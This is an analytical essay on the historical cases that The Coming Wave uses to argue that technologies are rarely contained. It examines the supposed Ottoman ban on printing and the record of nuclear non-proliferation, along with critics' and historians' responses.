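# Historical precedents for containing technology in The Coming Wave

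## The book's claim that technologies are rarely contained

*The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is a 2023 book about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living organisms. It claims that societies have rarely held back a powerful technology once it was invented, and concludes that AI and synthetic biology will spread as well and that the damage could be far worse. Four of its historical examples have their own scholarly literature: the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the limits biologists set on their own recombinant DNA experiments at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy ozone.

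Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, moved to Google after a decade there, then co-founded Inflection AI, and now runs Microsoft AI. He narrates the book in the first person and admits to being "biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters". The contribution of Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, is less clear. The title page lists him after the word "with", but he shares the copyright with Suleyman, and the Next Big Idea Club, which published a summary of the book by both men, calls them co-authors. He was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, and he works on strategy and communications at Microsoft AI, according to MIX Conference's *Michael Bhaskar* page. It seems fair to hold both men responsible for the historical argument and only Suleyman for the anecdotes.

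The 2025 paperback has a new subtitle, "AI, Power and Our Future", and a new afterword. The opening chapter is still titled "Containment Is Not Possible". That may once have been the title of the whole book, since the bookseller Abbey's lists *Containment Is Not Possible* under the American hardback's ISBN.

### What the authors mean by containment

The glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Chapter 3, which Rowe (2025) excerpted in *From the Page*, a publisher's blog, has a more demanding version, in which containment sometimes has to include keeping a technology from "proliferating in the first place". In a softer passage, which a reader copied onto LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, containment is in most cases about "meaningful control", such as ending a particular use, redirecting research or keeping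 a tool from people who would do harm with it.

Two tests of containment are whether a technology has spread to new people and whether anyone limits what people do with it once they have it.

Suleyman and Bhaskar count passenger aeroplanes among the inventions that spread widely, and practically every country has them. As an attempt to stop a technology from spreading, aviation would be a total failure. But few technologies have their use better controlled. Governments license pilots and certify each design, and when two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model for more than a year. Aviation can be used to argue that containment fails or that it works, depending on whether one looks at the number of planes or at how they are regulated, so it matters to ask of every case both whether the technology spread and whether its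 use was controlled.

### How a technology spreads

Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates". Their explanation begins with demand. An invention does something people want done, such as ploughing a field or taking a photograph, and gives whoever has it an edge. Rivals then copy it and improve on it. They describe invention as the work of competing inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and leaders, each with their own motives, so nobody can halt it.

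Competition brings the price down. According to figures extracted on LibraryThing, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022, and a benchtop machine for making DNA could be bought for $25,000. Lower prices bring in people who could never have afforded the first version, and as more people have a tool, more of them use it in ways its maker never intended. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, but most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers had no idea that their coolants would thin the ozone layer. The Coming Wave uses the phrase "revenge effects" for cases where a technology works against its own purpose, as when overuse of antibiotics makes them less effective. It calls the overall tendency of technologies to spread widely, with consequences that nobody can predict or control, the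 "containment problem".

Cost looks like the weakest part of this argument. In their Next Big Idea Club summary, Bhaskar and Suleyman grant that the most powerful technologies of earlier eras generally stayed with governments and a small rich elite, because a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power station was so expensive and hard to build. If a high price can keep a technology in few hands, then its spread depends on the price falling, and a government that can keep the price up has a way to contain it. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review of *The Coming Wave* for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, also single out falling cost, which they consider at least as important as scientific breakthroughs in driving innovation.

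The authors give four reasons why AI and synthetic biology will be harder to contain than anything before them:

- **Asymmetry.** A few people can do harm out of all proportion to their numbers. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor argued that a single person with the right equipment could probably kill a billion people.
- **Hyper-evolution.** The technologies improve so fast that rules written for one version soon face another.
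- **Omni-use.** The same model or laboratory tool serves medicine, commerce and war, so a ban aimed at the harmful use also hits the valuable ones.
- **Autonomy.** The systems increasingly act without a person directing each step.

On top of these come the incentives: rivalry between states, very large profits and a research culture that publishes its results openly.

### The exceptions, and the turn to "must"

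Suleyman and Bhaskar allow some exceptions. Their list, as quoted on LibraryThing, consists of moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons, the Montreal Protocol, a European Union ban on genetically modified organisms in food, and a moratorium on human gene editing organised by scientists themselves. They describe these "glimmers" as "rare and often flawed", and say that they cover only "highly specific technologies", sometimes in narrow jurisdictions, and that none has a firm hold.

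Two of the entries need correcting. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are permanent bans, whereas a moratorium is a pause. The European Union does not prohibit genetically modified food but requires it to be authorised and labelled, and the European Commission has authorised dozens of modified crops for import as food and animal feed. This second entry is therefore a fairly ordinary case of controlling how a technology is used rather than stopping its spread.

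The title of the first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", is a forecast based on the historical record. The title of the thirteenth, "Containment Must Be Possible", expresses a need, so the two don't contradict each other. Suleyman thinks that uncontained technology leads towards catastrophe, that a state watchful enough to prevent every misuse would be a dystopia, and that a society that gave up on new technology would stagnate and perhaps collapse. He concludes that somebody has to find what he calls the "narrow path", and writes that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about how hard it will be.

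The book also shifts its test of containment from whether a technology's spread can be stopped to whether its use can be controlled. Most of the ten steps at the end of the book concern use: safety features built into the technology, audits, licensing, different incentives for companies, and a more cautious culture among engineers. One step, on choke points in the supply chain, does concern spread, but only as a way "to buy time". A reader can therefore accept that history gives little hope of stopping spread and still think the ten steps are worth trying.

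### What reviewers made of the history

In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force complains that Suleyman tries to rally people to containment but undermines the effort by telling them that containment has largely failed before. Worley also finds most of the book's ten steps grandiose and largely unattainable. His first complaint has some force as a point about persuasion but is weaker as a point of logic, because past failures to keep technologies out of people's hands don't show how well licensing and inspection work.

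In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would call the book's central wave metaphor "simplistic". They don't explain why, but a wave arrives whatever anyone decides, so a history told in waves leaves out people's decisions to fund, buy or forbid a technology. They still find the arguments that containment is "not possible" compelling, but criticise the book's remedies most harshly. They consider an Apollo programme for AI safety naive because landing on the Moon was a well-defined engineering problem and governing AI across many countries is not.

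The reviewer for Raspberry Pi Official Magazine objects that the book supports a rule about all technology with "a handful of cherry-picked examples." Khooshabeh and Underwood do not dispute the containment problem, but they doubt that nation-states, which by nature compete with one another, are the right bodies to solve it.

None of these reviewers writes as a historian. Mitcham is a philosopher of technology, and he and Fuchs predict what historians would say without quoting one. Worley is a serving officer, Khooshabeh a cognitive scientist, and Underwood an army colonel who specialises in the ethics and law of armed combat. The historians Yuval Noah Harari and Anne Applebaum both praise the book in the paperback's opening pages, but neither discusses the cases there. The same pages quote strong praise from Bloomberg without naming the reviewer.

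Some historians had already written about the general idea without referring to Suleyman. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians of technology Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". If enough people in charge believe a technology can't be stopped, few of them will try to stop it.

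### The technologies that nobody remembers

A more serious version of the cherry-picking charge is that technologies are called "foundational" because they spread, so any survey of them, from the plough to the telephone, will find that nearly all of them spread. An estimate of how often societies hold a technology back has to include the abandoned ones too.

A year before the book came out, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, published *Paths Untaken* (2022) on Verfassungsblog. It collects technologies that looked promising, or even inevitable, to people at the time but arrived late, were abandoned or were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons. Nuclear-powered aircraft never entered service. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.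 A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early national computer network. Maas argues that such cases are easily overlooked because unbuilt weapons get far less attention in histories than new ones do. When people do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked.

Maas's longlist, which he has put at about 160 candidates, is broad, though. It includes delays that involved no restraint, such as that of the flying shuttle, which weavers went without until 1733 because nobody had thought of it. Other causes are open to dispute. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to a taste for touring and the idea that petrol engines were more masculine, but the poor range of its batteries would be enough to explain it. In the forum version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he describes the work as an initial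 primer and says many of the cases need further analysis.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gave a narrower list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It covers technologies that she guessed to be worth a lot of money and whose progress seemed drastically slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning, the genetic modification of human beings and a good deal of medical research. According to Grace, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. These are quick judgements by one author, and most of them concern delay rather than prevention. Nuclear power stations, for example, exist in about thirty countries.

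Her colleagues have since applied a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. Geoengineering meets this test, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

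The best defence of the book's claim is that people mostly gave up technologies that were narrow or easy to replace. Suleyman, in a line quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts AI with "a constrained, single-task technology, stuck in a tiny niche", and much of Maas's list fits that description. Long-range missiles made the nuclear-powered bomber pointless. Communications satellites did the same for Project Westford, an American scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. In other cases one country abstained and everybody else carried on, so the end of OGAS did not stop the internet. The essay gives no example of the whole world choosing to do without a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of an economy.

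Grace's examples are harder to dismiss. Nothing obvious replaces the editing of human embryos, and she points out that many countries barely pursue it, even though no explicit agreement stops them and a country that went ahead might gain an advantage. However, the payoff would take a generation to arrive, which must make abstaining easier. The reply also has a weakness, because people recognise a technology as general-purpose after it has spread through the economy, so one that was stifled early would probably look narrow today. An essay in The Guardian draws the opposite conclusion from the history of restraint, that no technology is inevitable, including artificial general intelligence. The lists don't support a claim that broad either. They show that "rarely contained" is too strong for technology in general, but they leave it more or less intact for the general-purpose technologies that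 Suleyman and Bhaskar care most about.

Maas has his own reasons for caution about AI. He finds that unilateral restraint was easier when a project had a long and uncertain road to completion with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks these conditions are weak or missing for AI. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a forum post that draws on the regulation of nuclear power, says AI offers a far quicker return than a reactor, since a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

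## The Ottoman Empire and the printing press

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, but Muslims in Istanbul had no press of their own until the 1720s. *The Coming Wave* uses the Ottoman Empire's resistance to printing as an example of a state that tried to keep out a powerful technology and eventually failed. Historians disagree about whether any sultan tried to stop printing. If one did, the example seems a good one, since an Ottoman sultan had great power over his subjects and few inventions have spread as far as printing.

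The Coming Wave's *Select bibliography* contains no specialist study of Ottoman printing. It does list Elizabeth Eisenstein's 1979 history of the printing press and *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tell the story of a ban as fact. In another book, Eisenstein wrote that prohibitions on printing "any text in Arabic script remained in effect for hundreds of years", a line Leber quotes in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*. Because the bibliography is selective, it can't establish where Suleyman and Bhaskar found the story.

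### The received story

In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Ottoman Turkish (written in Arabic script) in 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) quotes the supposed decree, under which "occupying oneself with the science of printing was punishable by death".

The ban is supposed to have lasted until 1727, when Ahmed III gave permission to print to Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, and Mehmed Said Efendi, who had been to Paris with his father's embassy a few years earlier. They could print dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography and similar subjects, but not religious law, commentary on the Koran, the traditions of the Prophet or theology. The copyists therefore kept their monopoly on religious books.

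*The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) lists sixteen works from the press, though Coşgel and colleagues count seventeen. The first, in 1729, was a two-volume Arabic–Turkish dictionary. A history of the West Indies and a Turkish grammar for French readers followed in 1730. In 1732 the press published Müteferrika's own treatise on government, a short work on magnetism, and the *Cihannüma*, or "Mirror of the World", a geography by the seventeenth-century scholar Kātib Çelebi. It issued Naima's history of the empire in 1734 and its last book, a Persian–Turkish dictionary, in 1742. Other printers published only about sixteen more books before the end of the century.

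Several presses operated in the empire before Müteferrika's. The brothers David and Samuel ben Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, set one up in Istanbul in 1493. Abgar of Tokat, an Armenian who had learned the craft in Venice, printed six books there between 1567 and 1569. A Greek monk, Nicodemus Metaxas, opened a press in 1627 and printed three books before janissaries, the sultan's infantry, destroyed it in January 1628. According to Sabev, Jesuit missionaries with French support had persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1706, two decades before Ahmed's decree, Christians in Aleppo began printing in Arabic type.

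Presses were operating in the capital within a decade of the supposed decree of 1485, so any ban must have been narrower than the popular version. It could have applied to Muslims or to the Arabic script, but not to presses in general.

### Schwartz's search for the decrees

In 2017, six years before *The Coming Wave*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz published "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" in the journal *Book History*. Ann Blair, who taught her at Harvard, describes the article's origin in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (Blair 2023). As a graduate student, Schwartz read a sentence about the ban of 1485 in a book on her reading list. She knew many Ottoman decrees but not that one, so she went looking for it.

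Schwartz found evidence for only two of the four decrees on printing that historians had mentioned, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants, the Bandinis, who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. People had been breaking open their shipments and taking the goods for little or no payment. The other decree is Ahmed's permission of 1727. Müteferrika reproduced it in his first book, and Schwartz concluded that he used it to promote his press.

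She traced the two missing decrees to a single French book. In 1584 André Thevet, a Franciscan priest who had spent time in Istanbul, wrote that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet gave no source. His date for the first order is two years earlier than the usual one, and the ban he described was on using printed books rather than making them. He also said that Armenians wrote their books only by hand, although Abgar had been printing in Istanbul seventeen years earlier. Leber points out that Bayezid received a printed Italian geography as a diplomatic gift in 1483, the year of the alleged ban. Thevet was generally careless, and Blair mentions that he was once sued for failing to credit the real writer of a travel account he had published.

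Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, a better-informed witness who knew the language and had lived among the janissaries as a prisoner of war, denied that printing was banned. In a passage reproduced in *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), a blog post with later updates, he wrote that the Turks avoided printing to protect the livelihoods of some ninety thousand copyists in Istanbul. He also called the ban a common belief, so the story was already well established by then.

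Later writers made the story of the ban seem better supported. In the late eighteenth century, an official of the French royal library cited Selim's order and referred to manuscript notes that nobody has since identified. Schwartz suspected that these also came from Thevet. Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, the first Ottoman to write a history of the subject, thought that his countrymen had valued printing from the start, but he blamed a religious faction for holding it back. In the twentieth century, Bernard Lewis, a widely read historian of the Middle East, endorsed the story of the ban, and an Arabic translation of his work spread it further. Schwartz argued that the story was useful both to Europeans, who could use it to portray the East as backward, and to Ottoman and Arab historians, who could present the arrival of print as the start of a modern age.

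Her larger complaint was with the question of why Ottomans did not print. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* reproduces, she wrote that scholars who ask it "maintain the expectation that print would revolutionize society". They treat Europe's history as normal and any other as a delay that needs an excuse.

*Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025) summarises Schwartz's conclusion as being that there never was such a ban. This is a little stronger than the evidence allows. Coşgel and colleagues report that a Turkish scholar dismissed one supposed sighting of the edict in 1916 by pointing out that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. If so, a real decree of 1485 would be missing from them too. Pearse makes much the same point and thinks there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whatever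 its legal form.

Some evidence also suggests a smaller restriction. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, reported that Jewish printers there could not print in Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector wrote that he would have to print an Arabic text in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type used. John-Paul Ghobrial, whom Sabev cites, suggests that such rules gave rise to the legend. The historian Anton Howes, quoted in Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?*, also finds that nearly all the evidence of suppression concerns non-Muslims. A restriction of this kind seems the most likely account of what the authorities did, but it doesn't explain why Muslims chose not to print.

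### Why a sultan might have wanted a ban

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin wrote before Schwartz and concede that nobody has authenticated the edict. They still believe that some severe restriction was in force, partly because Ahmed promised in his decree that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. This is weak evidence, because the image would suit any welcome novelty. The translation that Pearse reproduces also doesn't mention an earlier prohibition, which would be an odd omission if two sultans had threatened printers with death.

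Their explanation of the restriction is more interesting than their evidence for it. They explain why the Ottomans took up guns quickly and printing very slowly by looking at what each technology did to the sultan's revenue. A general dislike of foreign inventions can't account for the difference.

In their model, a ruler's subjects produce a surplus S₀, of which he collects a share β₀. The size of the share depends on his legitimacy, because people who accept his right to rule are more willing to pay their taxes. A new technology multiplies the surplus by θ, which runs from 1 if he suppresses it to a maximum of θ* if people may use it however they like. It also changes his share to β₀e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens his legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. His revenue is then:

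β₀S₀ × θe^(γθ)

Allowing a little more use raises this revenue as long as 1 + γθ is positive. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that unrestricted use would triple the surplus, so that θ* = 3:

- If γ is −0.2, his revenue keeps rising all the way to θ = 3, and he lets people do as they like. He loses some legitimacy, but the extra wealth more than makes up for it.
- If γ is −0.5, his revenue peaks at θ = 2. He permits some uses and forbids the rest.
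- If γ is −1.5, every use costs him more than it brings in, so he suppresses the technology, even though his subjects would have been richer with it.

Rulers also have to pay to enforce a ban. Coşgel and colleagues argue that a ban on printing in one script is cheaper to enforce than a ban on a list of titles, which would explain why the sultans left Hebrew and Armenian presses alone.

Printing would have greatly reduced a sultan's legitimacy by weakening the religious scholars who supported him. They preached the Friday sermon in his name and could approve his taxes. One sixteenth-century chief jurist, Ebu's-su'ud, ruled that a tithe could lawfully be as high as half the crop. The scholars' authority rested on their control of learning, which passed by word of mouth from teacher to pupil. If people could learn from cheap books instead, the scholars would lose influence and the sultan would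 lose the benefit of their support. Guns had the opposite effect. They helped win territory to tax and made soldiers more effective at collecting the money, so γ was positive, and most janissaries carried firearms by the middle of the sixteenth century.

On this account, European kings had less to fear from printing because they had come to depend less on the Church well before Gutenberg. Coşgel and colleagues explain the sultan's decision to permit printing in 1727 in the same way. By then a few families dominated the top religious posts, the scholars' reputation had suffered, and the sultan relied more on provincial notables, so printing threatened less of his support. His permission excluded religious books, which fits the model's middle case fairly well.

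Nobody can measure γ, which weakens the model. The economists infer that printing threatened the sultan's legitimacy largely from his restrictions on it, but whether he restricted it is disputed. Some religious scholars also supported the press once it existed. Ahmed's decree appointed three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to oversee the proofreading, and according to Sabev, sixteen senior religious officials praised Müteferrika's treatise in favour of printing. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that the people who revived the press after Müteferrika's death came mainly from the upper ranks of the religious scholars. Coşgel and colleagues could answer that the scholars had little to fear from dictionaries and maps, and that by 1727 the danger had passed. But their model would be more convincing if a sultan or jurist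 were on record as worrying that printing threatened the sultan's legitimacy.

### The trade in manuscripts

Another assumption of the model is that printing would have made Ottoman society noticeably richer. But several historians now think that few people wanted printed books, in which case a sultan had little to gain by allowing them and nobody was pressing him to do so.

Shafir (2024), in *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, writes that Ottoman copyists produced nearly every book, pamphlet and letter by hand until the late nineteenth century. Handwritten copies of pamphlets by the Damascus scholar Nābulusī reached readers in Sarajevo and Baghdad, so an author did not need a press to be widely read. Sabev adds that students and scholars made their own copies, that endowed libraries lent books and that Istanbul had a busy second-hand book trade. He concludes that the Ottoman elite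 was neutral towards printing rather than hostile.

Some of the best evidence for weak demand is the commercial failure of Arabic books printed by the Medici press in Rome. In the 1590s the press produced editions of Avicenna's medical *Canon*, a commentary on Euclid and a geography by al-Idrisi, partly for sale in the Ottoman Empire. Antoine Galland, a French orientalist who lived in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw a copy of the Avicenna that a bookseller had been unable to sell for a long time, although handwritten copies cost far more. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 copies of the Avicenna, 1,967 of the Euclid and 1,129 of the geography. But these were foreign books, and readers knew European editions of Arabic texts for their mistakes, so they may have disliked these books without objecting to printing itself.

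Cost was probably another obstacle. Arabic letters join and change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needs far more pieces of type. According to Howes, an ordinary European type case was about three feet wide and had about 150 compartments, while that of an early Ottoman press reportedly measured eighteen feet and had about 900. A printer had to be confident of selling many books to justify that expense.

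Events after 1727 also suggest that the law was not the main obstacle. With the sultan's permission, Müteferrika produced about one book a year, and the trade then almost stopped. It grew quickly only in the nineteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues count 278 books from six new presses in the decade after 1831, when the government founded a press for its official newspaper. But religious books, which probably had the largest market, remained off limits until 1802, so Müteferrika's poor output is an imperfect measure of demand. According to a report of 1747, scribes and scholars had defeated a plan for a press under Mehmed IV (1648–1687) because they feared cheap competition. The report is second-hand, but it agrees with what Marsigli heard.

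Low demand, costly type and the copyists' resistance are compatible explanations, and they explain more than the decrees do. They also fit Schwartz's work on nineteenth-century Cairo, where, as Blair and Zeghal describe that work, printing succeeded by growing out of the manuscript business, with customers commissioning printed books much as they had commissioned handwritten ones.

### A ban that failed?

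Neither Schwartz nor the three economists discuss *The Coming Wave*, but their work suggests a problem with its use of the Ottoman case. If the sultans never banned printing, and the Ottomans were content with their scribes, they were not trying to contain the press, and the case can't show that containment fails.

If there was a ban, it lasted 242 years, from 1485 to 1727. It would have failed almost immediately to stop the technology from spreading, since the Nahmias brothers had a press running by 1493. But it would have kept Muslim printers from publishing in Arabic script for the whole period, and few people who want to restrict a dangerous technology would call that degree of control over its use a failure.

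The best defense of *The Coming Wave* is that printing did eventually arrive. The book describes a tendency that plays out over generations, so even a long delay doesn't contradict it. Its account of how technologies spread also begins with demand, so slow uptake would be expected in a place with good scribes and expensive type. When the army's new engineering school needed textbooks in the 1790s, the state set up a press to print them.

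This defends the general claim about spread quite well, but it gives up the Ottoman case as an example of a failed ban. It also sets no time limit on the claim. If a technology can stay out for two and a half centuries and still count as uncontained, hardly any restriction could count as a success, because somebody might always lift it later.

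## Nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Eighty-one years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group does. *The Coming Wave* treats nuclear weapons as the most contained technology in history, but only a partial exception to its rule that technologies spread. The reviewer for Raspberry Pi Official Magazine was surprised that the book singles them out as the only success. Governments certainly tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, whether or not the Ottoman sultans tried to do the same with printing.

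### A partial exception

Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the containment of nuclear technology "was no accident". They credit "a conscious nonproliferation policy of the nuclear powers", helped by how complex and expensive a bomb is to make. Fear also played a part, because Hiroshima had shown what the weapon does. *The Real Problem Isn’t Invention. It’s Containment (Ch3)* (2026), a blog's summary of the chapter, notes that the book also cites luck.

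The book's examples of luck include safety switches that failed and a Soviet submarine officer who refused to fire. The officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard a submarine that an American destroyer tried to force to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The captain and the political officer decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, which Moscow had already authorised submarine commanders to do without asking. According to The New York Review of Books, only Arkhipov's presence prevented a nuclear confrontation.

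At least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, according to a document that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained and that Bruce Blair (2014) cites in a review of Schlosser's book. Thirty-two of the accidents were serious. In 1980 a maintenance worker in Arkansas dropped a tool that punctured a missile's fuel tank, and the explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead a thousand feet into the air. B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina, Spain and Greenland during the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive.

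All these incidents happened in states that already had nuclear weapons. Luck may explain why nobody has used one in war since 1945, but it doesn't explain why Sweden or Japan never built one. The near misses therefore weaken the book's use of nuclear weapons as an exception when the question is whether a technology's use can be controlled, but not when it is whether its spread can be stopped.

### The terms of the treaty

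The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built a bomb.

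The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to make or acquire the weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, they keep the right to civil nuclear energy, with help from the states that have it. MEED's *In search of a response to the new nuclear age* points out that they also gain some reassurance that their rivals will stay non-nuclear. For many governments, this probably mattered more than the help with nuclear energy.

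The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections. A government declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. According to *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of lecture slides, they aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the material has not been in a reactor, they aim to detect its loss within a month. A skilled designer can make a bomb with less than these amounts. Inspectors also can't physically stop a government from taking the material, only make it likely that other governments find out.

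This system had a large gap, because inspectors mostly visited sites governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples, but states can choose whether to sign it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. An IAEA speech calls the phrase "non-proliferation regime" "a bit of a deliberate overstatement", since the agreements bind only the states that sign them. Members may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, the first state to do so, and the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council the following month. The Council imposed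 broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea tested a weapon.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and seven in 1975, counting India, which had tested a device the year before. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine.

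Others shared Kennedy's pessimism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Third Nuclear Age* quotes the satirist Tom Lehrer, whose song "Who's Next?" named Indonesia and South Africa as future nuclear powers. In 1975 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues expected some forty states to have the technical means to build a bomb by 1985, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*. They were predicting how many states could build one, whereas Kennedy was predicting how many would have one. Many states that could have built a bomb did not, so technical difficulty alone can't explain the small number of nuclear powers.

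Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all ended work that could have led to a nuclear weapon. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had returned them to Russia by the end of 1996, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Lists of states that have shown restraint can quickly become outdated. Mitchell Reiss's *Bridled Ambition* (1995), which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, covers nine countries that had capped, curtailed or reversed their programmes, but three of them, India, Pakistan and North Korea, carried out nuclear tests within about a decade of its publication.

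South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It mined its own uranium, enriched it at a plant near Pretoria and had six bombs by 1989. Its government had feared a Soviet-backed attack while its army fought in Angola and Namibia, and apartheid had left it without allies. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bombs now hindered a return to normal diplomacy. Some historians think his government also gave them up because it didn't want a Black majority government to inherit them.

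De Klerk ordered the dismantling in early 1990. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors then compared years of production records with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing. The decision to disarm followed from a change in South Africa's security and politics, not from the treaty, but the treaty gave the government a recognised way to prove that the weapons were gone. South Africa kept the enriched uranium, under inspection, and its engineers kept their knowledge, so the book is right that people can't uninvent a technology.

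### Why so few states built the bomb

Cost and complexity explain less than the book implies. North Korea built a bomb despite a famine, while West Germany and Japan, far richer and more technically advanced, did not. The design was not a great secret either. In an American government experiment in the 1960s, three young physicists with no weapons experience worked out a design from public sources, and experts judged that it would probably have worked. The hard part was making the plutonium or enriched uranium. That difficulty is a good explanation for why terrorists have no bomb, but it does little to explain why rich industrial states like West Germany and Japan didn't build one.

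The treaty's own effect is difficult to measure because the governments most likely to sign were those with no interest in the bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with similar non-members, adjusting for how willing each state was to bind itself by treaty. They still found that states that had ratified were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They give the treaty itself more credit than the book, which presents it as one part of the nuclear powers' policy. However, no such adjustment can fully account for governments' private intentions, and the few states that stayed out include some with the strongest reasons to want a bomb.

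Francis Gavin, a historian of American foreign policy, gives more weight to American policy. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) he describes how the United States used alliance guarantees, arms sales, sanctions, threats to withdraw protection and even plans for preventive attack to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of these states were friendly, including South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for their defence and which American officials pressed in the 1970s to stop their programmes. This is close to the book's "conscious" policy, but Gavin attributes much of the restraint to a single dominant power, and a state with such a protector gave up less by forgoing nuclear weapons. His account also explains why West Germany and Japan abstained better than cost does.

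The nuclear powers did not consistently follow the policy of non-proliferation. France helped Israel build the reactor that supplied its plutonium, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design.

Jonathan Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* (2022) differs from *The Coming Wave* mainly on the motives behind the treaty. *The Coming Wave* presents the treaty as an attempt to contain a dangerous technology. Hunt argues that the existing nuclear powers wrote rules that protected their own standing and gave the United States a licence to police everyone else. Both accounts can be true, and self-interest may even have made the treaty more durable, since Washington and Moscow both gained from limiting the number of nuclear powers, though they agreed on little else.

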